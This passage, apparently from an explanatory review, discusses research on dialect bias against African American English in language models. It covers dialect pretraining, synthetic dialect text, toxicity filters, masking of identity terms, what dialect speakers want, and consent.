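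When the model rated tweets one at a time, fine-tuning reduced the gap between dialects for about half the traits. When it compared two tweets, the gap shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight, though these changes were generally smaller.

The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved in the one-at-a-time test. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulation as improved, but its results section reports that the gaps for both grew. The inconsistency may come partly from the direction of the scores, since a lower score means less bias for "intelligent" but more bias for "stupid". The finding that the benefits were uneven is more reliable than any list of the traits that improved.

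The fine-tuning used only tweets rated separately, so comparing tweets was a new task for the model. Training it on comparisons too might work better. Simply asking the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning but gave less consistent results.

Other remedies may work better than changing the data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six models were more likely to continue AAE text in standard English than in AAE. Adjusting a model's internal activations while it ran shifted this tendency more than fine-tuning or prompting did.

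### Adding more dialect text

The most direct response to a shortage of dialect text is to collect more of it, or to use the existing text more often during training (upweighting). Upweighting is cheaper but repeats any flaws in that text, including pages wrongly labelled as AAE. In C4, a developer would have to repeat each document labelled as AAE about 14 times to raise the share of such documents to 1%.

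In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) instead continued pretraining three models on new text, about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which contains speech and writing from places such as India, Nigeria and Jamaica. They then tuned the models on ordinary instructions. The table gives scores on a set of language tasks in standard English and on AAE versions of them.

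| Model and test | Original | After dialect pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, AAE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AAE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, standard | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, AAE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Dialect pretraining lowered scores on both standard English and AAE in all three models. The gap between them narrowed only because the standard English scores fell further.

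Qwen's AAE score rose well above its original level after tuning. Since the tuning examples were in standard English, the dialect text may explain little of the increase. Giving the original models the same tuning would help show how much each stage contributed.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether AAE text helps AAE speakers, because the corpus is organised by country and isn't a collection of AAE. Results in other varieties were mixed as well. Dialect pretraining raised Qwen's score on judging sentiment in British, Indian and Australian English by 3.8 points, but it barely changed Llama's score and lowered Gemma's by 3.0.

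Even this much text was hard to get. Painter and colleagues asked for text in more varieties, but some of the teams holding it didn't reply and others had no usable digital copy.

### Can synthetic dialect text fill the gap?

If real text is scarce, developers can alter standard text to resemble a dialect. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, with and without such changes. They then tested it on nine tasks in dialects of those languages. Averaging their results over the tasks gives these gains:

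| Text used for extra pretraining | Average gain on dialect tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| Random letter changes | 4.3 |
| Unaltered text | 2.8 |
| Random word pieces replaced | 2.8 |
| Sound changes modelled on dialects | 2.7 |
| Words split into different tokens | 2.2 |

Extra training on unaltered text accounts for most of the improvement. Inserting random typing errors added another 1.5 points, while imitating the sound patterns of dialects added nothing on average. The training seems to have made the model better at the language and more tolerant of odd spelling, rather than teaching it a particular dialect. The tasks measured accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the model would judge dialect speakers more fairly.

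Developers could also have a language model write the dialect text. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) tests how closely such text matches human AAE by comparing 1,000 life stories by each of three models with transcripts of 272 interviews with AAE speakers. The table shows uses per 10,000 sentences for four of the seven features counted.

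| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several negatives in a clause | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Completed "done" | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

The models underused most features. GPT-4o mini almost never wrote "ain't", but it dropped the copula nearly twice as often as people did and, in imitation tweets, used habitual "be" twice as often. The models also rarely used these features with the same subjects as human speakers did. In the life stories, for example, none of them used "done" after "he".

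The counts for rare features are less certain than the detector's reported accuracy suggests. Dunlap and McCoy report that their detector for habitual "be" was 99% accurate on only about 500 sentences. A detector that never found the feature would be 99.7% accurate, because only about 30 sentences in 10,000 contain it. The gaps for common features, such as multiple negatives, are too large to dismiss as detector error.

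The content was a problem too. Dunlap and McCoy read ten stories from each model and found many about absent fathers, gangs, poverty and escape through basketball or the army. Others described pride in Black history or mentoring young people. The prompts asked for the life story of an African American from a named city, which may have encouraged these themes, and the researchers don't say how often the same themes came up in the real interviews. But the stories repeated many phrases, so a corpus built from them would describe a few similar lives over and over.

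Black Americans in another study were more favourable. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) had 228 annotators judge passages continued by either a person or a model. Asked on a scale from −2 to 2 whether the text sounded like something a Black American would say, they rated GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews 1.01 and the real ones 0.39. They mostly disagreed that the models' text was mocking, but on the same scale they rated Llama 3's imitation tweets 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets.

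The two studies are compatible. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models real examples and the start of a real passage, while Dunlap and McCoy gave them only instructions. A short text can also sound convincing because it has more dialect features than people normally use, and a model trained on thousands of such texts would learn an exaggerated version of the dialect.

Painter and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded models for using dialect features. The training method that optimised most strongly for this reward produced the fewest recognisable dialect features. Developers therefore need native speakers to check synthetic text, and should label it so that nobody mistakes it for evidence of how people write.

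### Loosening or replacing filters

Loosening a filter brings back real writing without anyone having to collect or invent it, but it may also bring back abuse. Trhlik and colleagues used classifiers to find the toxic or hateful sentences in their corpus, about 3.4% of the total, and trained a model without them. The model's bias fell significantly, and its language scores also fell. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences lowered the scores by a similar amount but reduced bias much less.

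This is good evidence against simply dropping toxicity filters. But a bias score doesn't show how much harmless dialect a filter removes, and most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave AAE documents lower scores. So a filter could reduce stereotypes about Black people while also removing some of their writing.

Trhlik and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the toxic sentences. This kept nearly all the text, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting added Llama's own biases. Rewriting could also turn dialect into the standard variety, since models are strongly biased toward it.

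Replacing a filter is more promising than dropping it. A developer could train three otherwise identical models, one with the current filter, one with no filter, and one with a filter that AAE speakers had helped correct. Testing all three for stereotypes and accuracy on AAE would show whether the corrected filter avoids the trade-off.

### Masking names and identity terms

Masking deletes names and identity terms or replaces them with a neutral marker, so that a model can't learn to associate them with anything. Klu and Sethi tested a version of this on toxicity classifiers. They trained each classifier on comments and altered copies of them, and penalised it for scoring the two differently. They counted "flips", cases where changing the identity term changed the classification. The table gives the percentage-point change in the flip rate compared with the original classifier.

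| Change made to the copies | All comments | "Black" | "Homosexual" | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted terms on a short list | +0.37 | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.32 |
| Deleted terms on TIDE's list | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| Replaced terms with others | +0.34 | +0.36 | −0.30 | +0.26 |

If a plus sign means more flips, as Klu and Sethi's description implies, all three methods made the classifier slightly less consistent overall. Consistency improved in every case only for comments about homosexuality, and by less than one point. Klu and Sethi stress that the longer list led to fewer flips than the short one.

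Masking also leaves the other clues to a person's group in place, as the résumé experiments showed. And if the word "Dalit" is masked throughout a pretraining corpus, a model trained on that corpus can't answer questions about Dalits or recognise insults aimed at them.

Researchers can instead try to remove information about a group from a trained model's internal representations. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing gender information lowered bias in BERT and two smaller models. Removing race information did not lower bias, and it made the models less accurate.

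### What dialect speakers want

The main argument for collecting more dialect text is that people should be able to write as they normally do and still get good answers. Text from many real speakers could also offset some of the lyrics, advertising and mockery in current corpora. Neither argument requires a chatbot to answer in dialect.

Many speakers seem to make the same distinction. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. The respondents were more interested in tools that accept dialect, especially spoken dialect, than in tools that produce it.

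Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Most wanted the standard variety or the option to switch. They preferred the standard variety for email, but for text messages they were more open to software that adapts to their dialect.

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, asked 498 AAE speakers to answer hard questions about two short videos, with AI suggestions in AAE for one and in standard English for the other. Participants trusted the standard English suggestions more and relied on them more often, though both differences were small (0.19 and 0.12 standard deviations). Their stated preference for standard English was larger, at 0.44. Some enjoyed the AAE version, while others found it fake or mocking. One wrote, "I don't like the idea of AI using such language", especially if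 the programmer wasn't Black.

GPT-4 had translated the suggestions into AAE, so participants may have been rejecting a poor imitation rather than the dialect itself. The task also required short factual answers, and Sandoval's participants might have preferred the standard variety for those too.

### Consent, privacy and imitation

People who post text in public haven't necessarily agreed to let a company use it. Many of the tweets used in AAE research came from people who never knew that researchers had classified their dialect. Dunlap and McCoy point to concerns that developers use the work of Black artists without credit or payment, and they leave open whether models should imitate AAE at all.

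Asking each contributor for consent solves only part of the problem. A model trained on the words of speakers who agreed can still imitate people who refused. Deleting names may not protect contributors, since neighbours might recognise them from their stories. If a contributor later withdraws, deleting their text from the corpus doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from it.

*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) reports similar worries about a synthetic voice among the 17 African Americans in its focus groups. They feared exaggerated stereotypes and doubted that one voice could represent so many ways of speaking. They wanted African Americans to take part in every stage of the work.

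A developer could ask contributors for separate consent to test a model on their text, to train it to understand the dialect, and to train it to write in the dialect. Someone might agree to the first two and refuse the third. Honouring that refusal would be difficult, because pretraining on a text teaches a model to predict it, and a model that can predict a dialect can usually produce some of it. Developers can tune a chatbot to answer in the standard variety unless a user asks for something else, but it would still be able to imitate the dialect.
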